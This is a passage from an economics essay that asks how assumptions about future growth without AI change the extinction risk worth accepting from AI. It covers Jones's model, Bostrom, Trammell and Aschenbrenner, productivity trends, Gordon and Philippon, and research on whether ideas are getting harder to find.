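Ordinary growth could still matter indirectly, since people might value their remaining years less if they expected to stay at today's income. Jones doesn't model this, but when he sets the value of life at $5 million, the optimal share is still 8.3 percent. The average across 10 million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1 percent. In a third of them the optimal share is zero, mostly because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. A growth forecast would be necessary only if the safety measures also delayed the AI, because incomes would then grow at the ordinary rate in the meantime.

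Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would keep everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy as long as

risk of extinction < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97 percent

Economic growth could enter through the weights that Bostrom puts on the quality of life before and after the launch. Suppose a year of life without superintelligence came to be worth 7 units of well-being instead of 6, while a year with it stayed at 6. (Seven is the ceiling in Jones's model for γ = 2.) The cutoff would then drop by less than half a percentage point. The effect is larger when the AI does less for health. In Bostrom's case where AI adds only 20 years of life, the same change would lower the cutoff from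 33 to 22 percent.

Ordinary medical progress matters more to Bostrom's results. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because most people alive today could expect to survive the wait.

### Is a world without AI safe?

Bostrom objects to treating the world without superintelligence as a risk-free baseline, partly because other dangerous technologies will keep appearing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) develop this objection formally in *Existential Risk and Growth*, where they criticize models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, growth can lower the total risk.

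The reason is exposure time. Suppose existing weapons and pathogens cause a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year. If technology then stands still, that risk never goes away. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 percent, and over 5,000 years it is below 1 percent. A growing society might instead develop better vaccines or become rich enough to pay for more safety. In the model, the annual risk δ depends on the level of technology A, and the total risk is

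X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

The chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X). Moving through a dangerous stage of technological development twice as fast halves humanity's exposure to that danger.

This works only if the annual risk eventually falls toward zero fast enough. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the risk can fall even when new technology is always dangerous in itself. This requires that a society could reduce the risk by holding its consumption constant and putting all further gains into safety. It also requires γ above 1, so that richer people prefer to buy safety.

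In their example, with γ = 1.5 and growth of 2 percent, the annual risk is 0.1 percent today and keeps rising for about 25 years before it falls. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Skipping ahead ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, so a modest acceleration has little benefit.

A permanent slowdown reduces the chance of long-run survival far more. If technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, then under the same settings the power must be above five for there to be any chance of surviving indefinitely. On the constant-population path from the first section, income grows roughly with the cube root of time, so a catastrophe is eventually certain, just as it is under complete stagnation. Growth of 0.3 percent a year forever would avoid that certainty, but the annual risk would ultimately fall by just 0.06 percent a year,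 compared with 0.4 percent when growth is 2 percent.

Faster technological progress can also increase the risk of catastrophe if safety doesn't keep pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result assumes that all technologies advance together. They give a counterexample in which protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast other technologies advance. In that case, faster progress can make catastrophe certain when survival would otherwise have been possible.

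### When faster progress adds risk

The exposure argument also assumes that the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from trying new ones, stopping may be safest, because nobody runs the later experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this and extend their model so that annual risk also rises with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If policy doesn't respond, the total risk from developing a given set of technologies is then proportional to speed^(ζ − 1).

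With ζ = 1, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, so speed doesn't change the total risk. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the annual risk but only halves the time, so the total risk doubles. With ζ = 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total risk by about 30 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed lowers the total risk in a wider range of cases when a government responds to the danger. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

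Models of learning give a reason ζ might be above 1. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and some side effects appear only after enough time has passed. Scaling up is irreversible, so a firm that moves quickly may be stuck with a danger it would have discovered by waiting. According to Jones's summary, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) likewise shows that irreversible harm can justify adopting a technology later. A lower no-AI baseline would increase the loss from each year of waiting, but waiting would still provide the same information.

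The decision to adopt AI depends on how much of the existing danger the AI would remove. In Jones's adoption model with γ = 2, the cutoff is 4.9 percent if the world without AI is perfectly safe. Adding a background risk of 0.1 percent a year barely changes the cutoff if the risk continues with AI, but raises it to 9.6 percent if the AI eliminates the risk. Cutting baseline growth from 2 percent to 1 percent raises the cutoff by less than that.

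Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed the 0.1 percent risk to match a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. Growiec and Prettner consider the background risk much smaller. Their rough estimates imply that humanity would last at least several thousand years without transformative AI, and possibly far longer. At a background risk of 0.01 percent a year, or one catastrophe in 10,000 years on average, eliminating that risk raises the cutoff only to 5.4 percent. They also point out that AI could instead increase the background risk, for example by helping to design deadly pathogens, which would lower the cutoff.

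## Will the frontier keep growing at two percent a year?

American income per person has grown at nearly the same average rate for 150 years, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Wynne and Derr put that rate at about 1.9 percent a year between 1870 and 2024. This record is the main reason to assume 2 percent growth. It is a strong reason for the next few decades but a weaker one after that, because several of the things that produced the trend may be running out.

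### The American record

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) extends the trend in US income per person from 1880 to 1929 forward to 1987. The forecast misses by only about 5 percent, even though income per person fell by more than a quarter in the Depression, because the economy then made up the lost ground. Even very large shocks therefore seem to have moved income off its trend only temporarily, so a model of the next 50 years can reasonably ignore recessions.

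The test doesn't show why growth stayed steady, because the record would look the same whether the causes were permanent or temporary. Temporary causes can sustain steady growth for a century if they happen to follow one another, as rising school attendance and a growing research workforce did. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks that automating intelligence could well speed up growth despite the stable record.

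Other rich countries have grown at average rates similar to that of the United States, but most have grown less steadily. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person grew about 1.8 percent a year between 1870 and 2008 in the United States, France and Germany, 1.5 percent in Britain and 2.5 percent in Japan. But France, Germany and Japan grew 4 to 8 percent a year for a generation after 1950, while they were catching up with the United States, and far more slowly afterwards. Italy's income per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000.

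Treating the United States as the frontier also relies partly on hindsight. Britain was richer in 1870, and an economist who chose to follow it instead would have seen average growth of 1.5 percent. In Jones's adoption model with γ = 2, a baseline of 1.5 percent raises the extinction-risk cutoff from 4.9 percent to 5.9 percent.

### The slowdown since the mid-2000s

Most evidence on recent growth concerns labor productivity, or output per hour of work. Income per person also depends on how many hours the average person works, so the two can grow at different rates when a population ages.

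US labor productivity grew 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6 percent after that, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine*, an article from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, describes a sharper drop, from nearly 3 percent a year in 1995–2004 to about 1.5 percent in the 2010s. He adds that total factor productivity shows the same pattern and that most other economies slowed down too. Twelve years of growth at 1.5 percent instead of 2.3 leave output per hour about 9 percent lower than it would have been.

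Productivity growth has slowed before. It was fast after the Second World War, slow from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, fast for about a decade and then slow again. An economy that grew 3 percent a year for just under half the time and 1.5 percent for the rest would average 2.2 percent, which is the US average since 1947. A slow decade or two is therefore weak evidence that the long-run average has fallen. But such swings make a 50-year forecast very uncertain even if nothing fundamental changes. Over 50 years, output per hour would double at 1.5 percent growth and increase 4.5-fold at 3 percent.

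ITIF favors the explanation that slow periods are gaps between major technologies. Once a technology such as electricity or the semiconductor is cheap and good enough, it brings 20 to 30 years of strong growth, and then growth slows until the next one is ready. On this view the slowdown should end by itself. But ITIF expects AI and robotics to end it, which makes the explanation awkward to use for a no-AI baseline.

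Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubts that fast growth will return. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed almost every part of daily life, and that many of those changes can happen only once. For example, running water meant people no longer had to carry water, and travel sped up from the horse to the jet but has hardly sped up since. He also lists "headwinds" that slow growth: an aging population, schooling that has stopped rising, growing inequality and government debt. For 2015 to 2040, he forecast growth of 1.2 percent a year in output per hour, 0.8 percent in income per person and 0.3 percent in the after-tax income of the typical American.

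Of these three numbers, 0.8 percent is the relevant one because Jones's model uses average consumption. Gordon's forecast for the typical American is lower still, mostly because of inequality and debt. If income per person grew 0.8 percent a year for 25 years and 2 percent a year after that, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be 6.5 percent. If it grew 0.8 percent a year forever, which Gordon doesn't claim, the cutoff would be 8.0 percent.

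Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at the same university, has long disputed the technological half of Gordon's argument. He points out that science advances partly through better instruments, which are still improving fast, and that earlier generations also failed to foresee the inventions that made their grandchildren rich. This is a good reason to distrust a list of what is left to invent, but it doesn't provide a growth rate for a model. Recent data challenge Gordon's forecast more directly. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. This measure usually grows a little faster than the whole-economy measure Gordon forecast, but by less than a percentage point. But his forecast runs until 2040, and the headwinds from aging and schooling don't depend on guesses about inventions.

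Dietrich Vollrath, of the University of Houston, reaches a similar growth rate but concludes that slower growth mostly reflects success. In *Fully Grown* (2020) he calculates that growth of US income per person fell from 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the 20th century to 1 percent between 2000 and 2016. He traces about two thirds of the fall to slower growth in human capital, meaning the number of workers relative to the population, and those workers' education and experience. Families chose to have fewer children as incomes rose and women gained more control over their lives, and a generation later the workforce stopped growing faster than the population. The shift towards services accounts for another 0.2 percentage points. As goods became cheaper, people spent more of their income on services such as health care and teaching, where productivity rises slowly.

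His dates make the slowdown look somewhat worse than it was, since they run from the end of a boom to the weak years after the financial crisis. Part of the slowdown should also eventually end, because retirements lower growth only until the age structure settles. But the earlier boost from women taking paid jobs and from longer schooling is over and will not come back, so a return to 2.25 percent would need some new source of growth.

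Whether slow growth is a success makes little difference to the cost of caution in Jones's model, which rises whatever the reason for the slowdown. (One could object that the model leaves out the smaller families and extra leisure that people got in exchange, and so makes the future without AI look poorer than it is.)

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, questions whether growth was ever a matter of percentages. In *Additive Growth* (2022) he compares two descriptions of TFP, where A is its level in year t:

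exponential: A(t + 1) = A(t) × (1 + g)

additive: A(t + 1) = A(t) + b

In the exponential model, new ideas multiply what people can already do, so total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant percentage g each year. In the additive model, new ideas add a constant amount b each year, which becomes a smaller percentage as TFP rises. Philippon finds that the additive model fits and forecasts postwar US data better than the exponential one, and finds the same for other rich countries. On US data from 1890 to 2022, the additive model also beats exponential models whose growth rate can drift or jump.

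The frontier income of $60,000 from the first section rises by $1,200, or 2 percent, in the first year. If it keeps rising by $1,200 every year, it reaches $120,000 after 50 years, by which time growth has fallen to 1 percent a year. After 100 years, income is $180,000 and growth is about 0.7 percent.

But Philippon's evidence is about TFP, and income should slow down less than that because businesses also invest in more equipment as technology improves. In the standard model, with capital earning a third of output, income per person is proportional to TFP to the power of 1.5. Income growth of 2 percent today then requires TFP growth of 1.33 percent, and adding that same amount to TFP every year gives the path in the last column. The table shows income as a multiple of today's, with the growth rate at that date in brackets.

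| Years from now | Constant 2 percent | Income rises by a constant amount | TFP rises by a constant amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 2.0 (1.0%) | 2.2 (1.2%) |
| 100 | 7.4 (2%) | 3.0 (0.67%) | 3.6 (0.86%) |
| 300 | 403 (2%) | 7.0 (0.29%) | 11.2 (0.40%) |

In Jones's model with γ = 2 and an effective discount rate of 2 percent, the cutoff is 6.3 percent if income rises by a constant amount and 5.9 percent if TFP rises by a constant amount. Both are close to the 6.0 percent for the mild slowdown in the earlier table of paths. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the cutoffs are 5.4 and 4.8 percent, compared with 3.5 percent under steady growth.

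Additive TFP is compatible with 150 years of steady income growth because other sources of growth, such as longer schooling, can offset declining TFP growth for a long time. Once those sources are used up, income growth would slow.

A better reply is that the yearly addition to income has not always been constant. Philippon finds that it jumped in the United States in the early 1930s and in Britain around 1830, and he links such breaks to major technologies. If such jumps doubled the yearly addition once a century, income after 300 years would be 15 times today's instead of seven times. Two or three breaks in several centuries are too few to predict the next one, so the additive model is more reliable for the coming decades than for the coming centuries.

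The two descriptions also differ very little at first. If income growth is additive, the growth rate would fall from 2 to 1.67 percent after ten years. Past swings between fast and slow periods have been about 1.5 percentage points, so no plausible data from the next few years would let us distinguish the two.

### Has a faster period begun?

The newest productivity figures look good. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent and was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on November 5. Output per hour has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019.

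Quarterly growth figures are very noisy. In figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had published by the summer, annualized growth ranged from −4.9 percent in early 2022 to 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, then fell to 0.3 percent two quarters later. The bureau also revises its estimates after publication. In November it raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, and its next revision of the third quarter is due on December 8.

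Some economists think trend productivity growth has already risen. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts it at 2.5 percent, up from under 2 percent in 2009–2019, which would rival the boom around 2000 if it lasted. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that he doesn't foresee the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for (Feng, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, 2026).

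Statistical estimates are more cautious. In a May speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis president Musalem (2026) reported that his staff saw a 25 percent probability that the economy was in a high-growth period in the first quarter. He called the national data inconclusive.

The staff used a regime-switching model, which assumes that trend growth stays near one of two levels for years at a time and occasionally jumps to the other, while quarterly growth varies around the trend. The model uses recent data to estimate how likely growth is to be at each level currently. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth*, which uses a model of this kind, describes the probabilities as assessments of recent data, not definitive predictions. A 25 percent probability of being in a fast period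 today is compatible with several fast periods over the next century.

The estimates also fluctuate and lag behind events. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning* (2025) used the same approach about a year earlier and got 41 percent. Its model took up to two years to detect the shifts of 1997 and 2005. The 25 percent figure followed two weak quarters. Since then, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has raised its growth figures for 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points each, to 3.2 and 2.3 percent, and has reported two better quarters. A new estimate would probably be higher, though it is hard to guess by how much.

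The cause of the pickup matters more for a long-run baseline than its exact size. According to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), Federal Reserve research attributes much of it to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labor. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP at all. Musalem says that TFP growth has recovered to near its postwar average, but he thinks a recovery driven by automation and extra capital is unlikely to be very persistent. If workers get more machines but the technology doesn't improve, each additional machine adds less than the one before. The extra machines raise the level of output, but they are no reason to assume a higher growth rate for the next century.

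AI probably explains little of the pickup so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that most of the pickup predates generative AI. In November, the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, still placed AI's productivity gains "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). By contrast, the economist Alex Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, reads the revised national data as showing the first signs of AI gains. Syverson thinks AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration by itself but may be contributing now.

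He also warns that productivity statistics can be misleading for a long time after a major technology arrives. Firms spend money on retraining staff and reorganizing work, and national accounts record the cost but not the lasting asset it creates. Measured productivity is then too low at first and too high later. With earlier technologies, it may have been too low for well over a decade.

The cutoff changes by about one and a half percentage points across the range of growth rates in dispute. With γ = 2, it would be 5.9 percent if income per person grew forever at the 1.5 percent rate of the 2010s, and 4.5 percent if it grew forever at the recent rate of 2.2 percent.

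### Physical limits

Nobody expects 2 percent growth to last forever, even though the formulas assume it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calculates in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that after 8,200 years of such growth, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Expanding beyond the galaxy wouldn't help within 8,200 years, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and nothing travels faster than light.

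Economic value can grow without using more material, since a better film or medicine can use no more than a worse one. Karnofsky accepts that value per atom can rise a great deal, but he finds it hard to imagine it rising this far. His argument is about total output, whereas the no-AI baseline is about income per person, so a shrinking population would postpone the limit. At 2 percent growth, though, even a thousandfold fall in population would postpone it by only about 350 years.

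Energy could impose a much earlier limit. People use roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew 2 percent a year, it would match that sunlight in about 435 years, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable well before then. This limit applies only to growth that uses more energy, and income can grow faster than energy use. The United States uses about as much energy as it did in 2000, though its economy is more than 50 percent larger.

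At Jones's discount rate of 2 percent, these limits are irrelevant to the baseline, because the years after year 435 receive less than 0.02 percent of the total weight. A much lower discount rate makes them relevant only if the utility function has low curvature. At 0.2 percent with logarithmic utility, growth after year 435 provides 42 percent of the total value of growth. At the same discount rate with γ = 2, it provides almost none, because people would already be 6,000 times richer than today.

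Limits undermine results that depend on endless growth. In Growiec and Prettner's case with γ = 0.7, any limit on growth makes the value of the future without AI finite, though possibly very large, instead of infinite. The earlier finding that a perfectly patient planner accepts no risk changes less. With γ = 2 and income capped at 6,000 times today's level, the planner accepts a risk of up to about 0.002 percent.

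A fast-growing AI economy would reach any such ceiling much sooner. At 10 percent growth, a 6,000-fold increase takes 87 years. With logarithmic utility and a 2 percent discount rate, stopping growth on both paths at that level lowers Jones's cutoff from 36 to 31 percent. Nearly all of the change comes from the path with AI.

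## Are new ideas getting harder to find, and must growth slow as a result?

American research effort has risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. This is the main evidence for semi-endogenous growth theory, which the slowdown paths in the first section rely on. Most of the evidence suggests that growth will eventually slow, but it is much less clear when, because many people in China, India and elsewhere could still become researchers.

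### The idea production function

Growth economists treat new technology as something that research produces. In his 2022 review, Jones uses this formula:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and R is research effort, usually the number of researchers. (The formula leaves out a constant that sets the units.) The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Doubling research effort doubles growth if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, then after the level of technology rises by 1 percent, the same research effort produces about 3 percent less growth.

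Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it. A million office workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program, which somebody had to write only once. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and it is why more researchers can make everybody richer.

The formula also gives the long-run growth rate. Suppose technology grows at a constant rate g while the number of researchers grows at rate r. Then R^λ grows at λr a year and A^(−β) shrinks at βg a year. Growth stays constant only if the two cancel, so λr = βg, or

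g = λ × r / β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, which roughly fits the US record, technology grows 1 percent a year only if the number of researchers grows 3 percent a year. That means 20 times as many researchers after a century. Doubling their number just once doubles growth at first, but growth then falls back to its earlier rate, and income ends up 26 percent higher than it would have been. Since the share of people who do research can't rise forever, r, the growth rate of the number of researchers, must eventually equal population growth.

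### Research productivity in chips, crops, medicine and firms

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether a constant amount of research produces constant growth. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. They usually measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher pay for the same people doesn't count as more research. The figures in the table are from the 2017 working-paper version.

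| What improves | Period | Increase in research effort | Research productivity, change per year | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
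| Number of new drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | – |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2% | – |
| Sales of listed firms | Three decades | 4-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | −5.1% | 3.4 |

Computer chips are the clearest example of new ideas getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers and found that maintaining this pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Under their narrowest definition of chip research, the increase was still eightfold.

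Research productivity in chips fell quickly even though β is very low there. A 1 percent improvement makes the next one only 0.2 percent harder, but chips improved 35 percent a year, so the difficulty rose fast. In the whole economy, a 1 percent improvement raises the difficulty of the next one by more, but improvements come more slowly.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials, and results by the years of life saved as death rates fell. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research productivity in cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so ideas don't always get harder to find in every field.

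The evidence from firms is weaker. Bloom and colleagues left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank and followed only firms listed for at least two decades. Companies often go public while they are growing unusually fast, so their growth would tend to slow even if ideas were not getting harder to find. Including firms with shrinking sales, and treating their growth as 1 percent, barely changes the result, but it doesn't correct for the slowdown after listing.

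Research productivity across the US economy halved about every 13 years. A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States and also found falling research productivity.

### The temporary sources of past growth

If ideas keep getting harder to find, the source of past growth matters a great deal. Jones divides the 2 percent annual growth of US income per person since the 1950s into five parts. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, had similarly divided the growth of output per hour from 1950 to 2007. The table gives percentage points of growth per year.

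| Source | Jones | Fernald and Jones |
|---|---|---|
| More education and skill | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | Not relevant to output per hour |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | Not separated |
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Growing population | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Of the sources of growth in the table, only population growth can continue indefinitely. Americans' average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century. Each extra year of schooling raises output by roughly 5 percent, so this added about half a percentage point to annual growth. But schooling has largely stopped rising for people born since the 1970s. The share of the population in work rose from 55 to 62 percent after 1950, and it can't exceed 100 percent.

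"Better use of talent" mostly means that less discrimination let more women and Black Americans take jobs that suited them. Once everybody works where they are most productive, this source of growth will run out too. Jones calls the 0.3 points very uncertain because other research suggests that American manufacturing has become worse at putting workers and capital where they produce most.

The split between research and population is also less solid than it looks in the table. Jones calculated the 0.7 points as a remainder rather than measuring them directly. He attributed 1 point of growth to new ideas, assumed that λ/β is one third and that the labor force grows 1 percent a year, and credited what was left to the rising share of researchers. Fernald and Jones instead estimated λ/β from data. Research effort in advanced countries grew 4.2 percent a year and technology 1.6 percent, which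 gives a ratio of 0.38. The two ratios imply fairly similar growth from population, which is the part that can last.

### How far growth would fall, and how fast

With λ/β at one third and population growth of 1 percent a year, the formula gives the long-run rate of about 0.3 percent from the first section. Growth would approach this rate gradually. If it starts at g₀ and the long-run rate is g*, the time it takes to fall halfway is

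t = ln[(g₀ + g*) / g₀] / (β × g*)

Jones applies this to a fall in growth from 2 percent toward a long-run rate of 1 percent. With β = 3, growth falls halfway, to 1.5 percent, in 14 years. With the β of 0.2 found for chips, that takes 203 years.

Growth approaches its long-run rate more slowly when that rate is lower. Suppose schooling, employment and the use of talent stopped improving today, and the number of researchers began growing only as fast as the population. Growth would drop immediately from 2 percent to the 1 percent that comes from new ideas. With β = 3, it would fall to 0.67 percent after 29 years and would still be 0.44 percent after a century.

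In practice, the temporary sources of growth could last decades more. The next table assumes growth stays at 2 percent until they all end, then follows the path just described. The cutoffs are for Jones's adoption model with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent.

| When the temporary sources end | Income after 100 years, as a multiple of today's | Extinction-risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.8 | 8.5% |
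| In 25 years | 2.7 | 6.2% |
| In 50 years | 3.9 | 5.4% |
| Never | 7.4 | 4.9% |

The date the slowdown begins therefore matters more than the long-run growth rate. If it begins in 50 years, accepting the whole theory raises the cutoff by only half a point.

There are signs that the slowdown has already begun. If schooling and employment contribute nothing, Jones's accounting gives growth of 1.3 percent a year, close to the 1.5 percent of the 2010s. This is weak evidence, because growth has also slowed and recovered for other reasons, and average schooling in the workforce keeps rising for a while as older, less educated workers retire.

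### Objections to the measurement

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 working paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title, though that is the right question for a growth baseline.

The problem remains if the benchmark is constant yearly additions to technology rather than constant percentage growth. A constant number of researchers could sustain those additions if β were 1, as in Philippon's additive model, but with β near 3 the number of researchers must keep rising.

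Bloom and colleagues may also mistake duplicated research for harder ideas, because they mostly assume that λ is 1. This has little effect on the long-run forecast, which depends only on λ/β. We can estimate that ratio by dividing past growth in technology by past growth in research, so anyone who sets λ twice too high will also get a β that is twice too high. But the values of λ and β do affect how quickly growth slows. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the fall from 1 to 0.67 percent in the example above takes 58 years instead of 29.

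Mismeasured research is a bigger problem. Official statistics mostly record research in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers, and usually omit the work of starting a new kind of business. If the early figures missed a larger share of research than recent ones do, true research effort has grown more slowly than it seems, and ideas have not become so much harder to find. Suppose true effort grew 1 percent a year, in line with the population, while ideas still added 1 percentage point to growth. The ratio λ/β would then be 1, and new ideas could keep adding 1 point for as long as the population grew at that rate.

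Some evidence favors a higher ratio. Jones cites a study of European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 that estimates it at 0.7 to 1.3, and a study of Germans resettled after the Second World War that estimates it at 0.89. He suspects that both estimates are too high, because places that received more people may have drawn business away from other places, which adds nothing to the national total. He adds that economists have done remarkably little to measure this ratio, even though the long-run growth rate depends on it. If the ratio is 1, growth would still slow from 2 to 1 percent, and with permanent growth of 1 percent the cutoff is 7.3 percent.

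### Models in which steady research is enough

In the model that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize, β is zero. A fixed number of researchers can then keep technology growing at a constant rate forever, and adding more raises the growth rate permanently. Economists call such models fully endogenous. If Romer's model were right, growth could stay at 2 percent even if research and population did not grow.

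The simple version does not fit American history. With λ = 1, a 23-fold rise in research effort should have made productivity growth 23 times faster, and even with λ = 0.5, almost five times faster.

In the late 1990s several economists proposed a way around this. As the population grows, the economy produces more kinds of goods, and researchers spread across them. Total research rises, but the number of researchers per product does not, so each product keeps improving at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues chose their case studies largely to test this idea. If it were right, research productivity would hold steady within a single product such as corn or computer chips, but it fell sharply in both.

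They acknowledge that new kinds of products may be as easy to invent as ever, if a constant number of researchers worked on inventing them while all the extra research went into improving existing products. Their data don't rule this out, but they think it is unlikely because no growth model they know of explains why that number would stay constant while the population grew.

In principle, improving researchers' skills could sustain growth without adding researchers, but those skills would have to rise by a constant percentage forever. Jones points out that children whose parents had twice as much skill would then have to learn twice as much in each hour at school, and he finds essentially no evidence that they do.

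It is harder to say whether β will stay the same. Fernald and Jones point out that the idea production function describes the technology levels reached so far, and that its shape could change. A major new technology might make discoveries easier for a time, or useful ideas might run out altogether. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues more optimistically that although ideas get harder to find, people's ability to find them has generally improved even faster. It cites the acceleration of growth over the long run of history as evidence, but also says that part of the improvement came from putting in more effort. The historical acceleration is therefore poor evidence that growth could continue if research effort stopped rising.

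### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth. If a seed company develops a better variety but farmers don't plant it, yields stay flat and the research seems to have failed. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore asked separately whether research still produces ideas, which they measured by patents, and whether those ideas still produce growth.

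Fort and colleagues' data cover patenting by all American private-sector firms with employees since 1977. In the 2026 revision, they report that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent later got about 2.5 percent more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.7 percent more. The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster at the end.

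These results make it hard to argue that corporate laboratories have become worse at inventing. It is less clear whether they undermine the forecast of slower growth, because patent counts measure the number of new ideas, whereas β concerns percentage growth. Suppose a group of researchers adds 100 patents to a stock of 1,000, increasing it by 10 percent. Later, when the stock is 2,000, the same number of researchers adds 150. Each researcher now produces 50 percent more patents, but the stock grows by only 7.5 percent. In the formula, patents per researcher rise whenever β is below 1. The patent data therefore count against a β of 3 but not against one between 0 and 1, and any β above zero makes lasting growth depend on growing research.

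Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents per dollar need not mean faster growth in ideas, but note that the total stock of American patents has also been growing faster, with large swings over the past century. However, research spending roughly tripled over the period they study, so the stock's growth rate would have had to triple too for growth per research dollar to hold steady.

Critics also doubt that patents measure innovation. An article in Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* argues that if they did, the surge in patenting should have raised productivity growth, and it hasn't. This assumes that more innovation would have raised productivity growth, but Fort and colleagues think something other than a shortage of ideas has held growth back. The article's stronger point is that companies' revenue per dollar of research fell 65 percent in 30 years, according to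 Anne Marie Knott of Washington University.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay built on the 2025 version of the paper, blames markets for holding back growth. It cites research by Decker and colleagues showing that the most productive American firms no longer gain market share from weaker rivals as they used to. The Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) finds that inventors increasingly work for established companies, where they tend to produce lower-quality inventions. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) think the bottleneck is laboratory equipment and other research capital. They find that the productivity of research workers, measured by patent applications, has risen about 1 percent a year since 1968.

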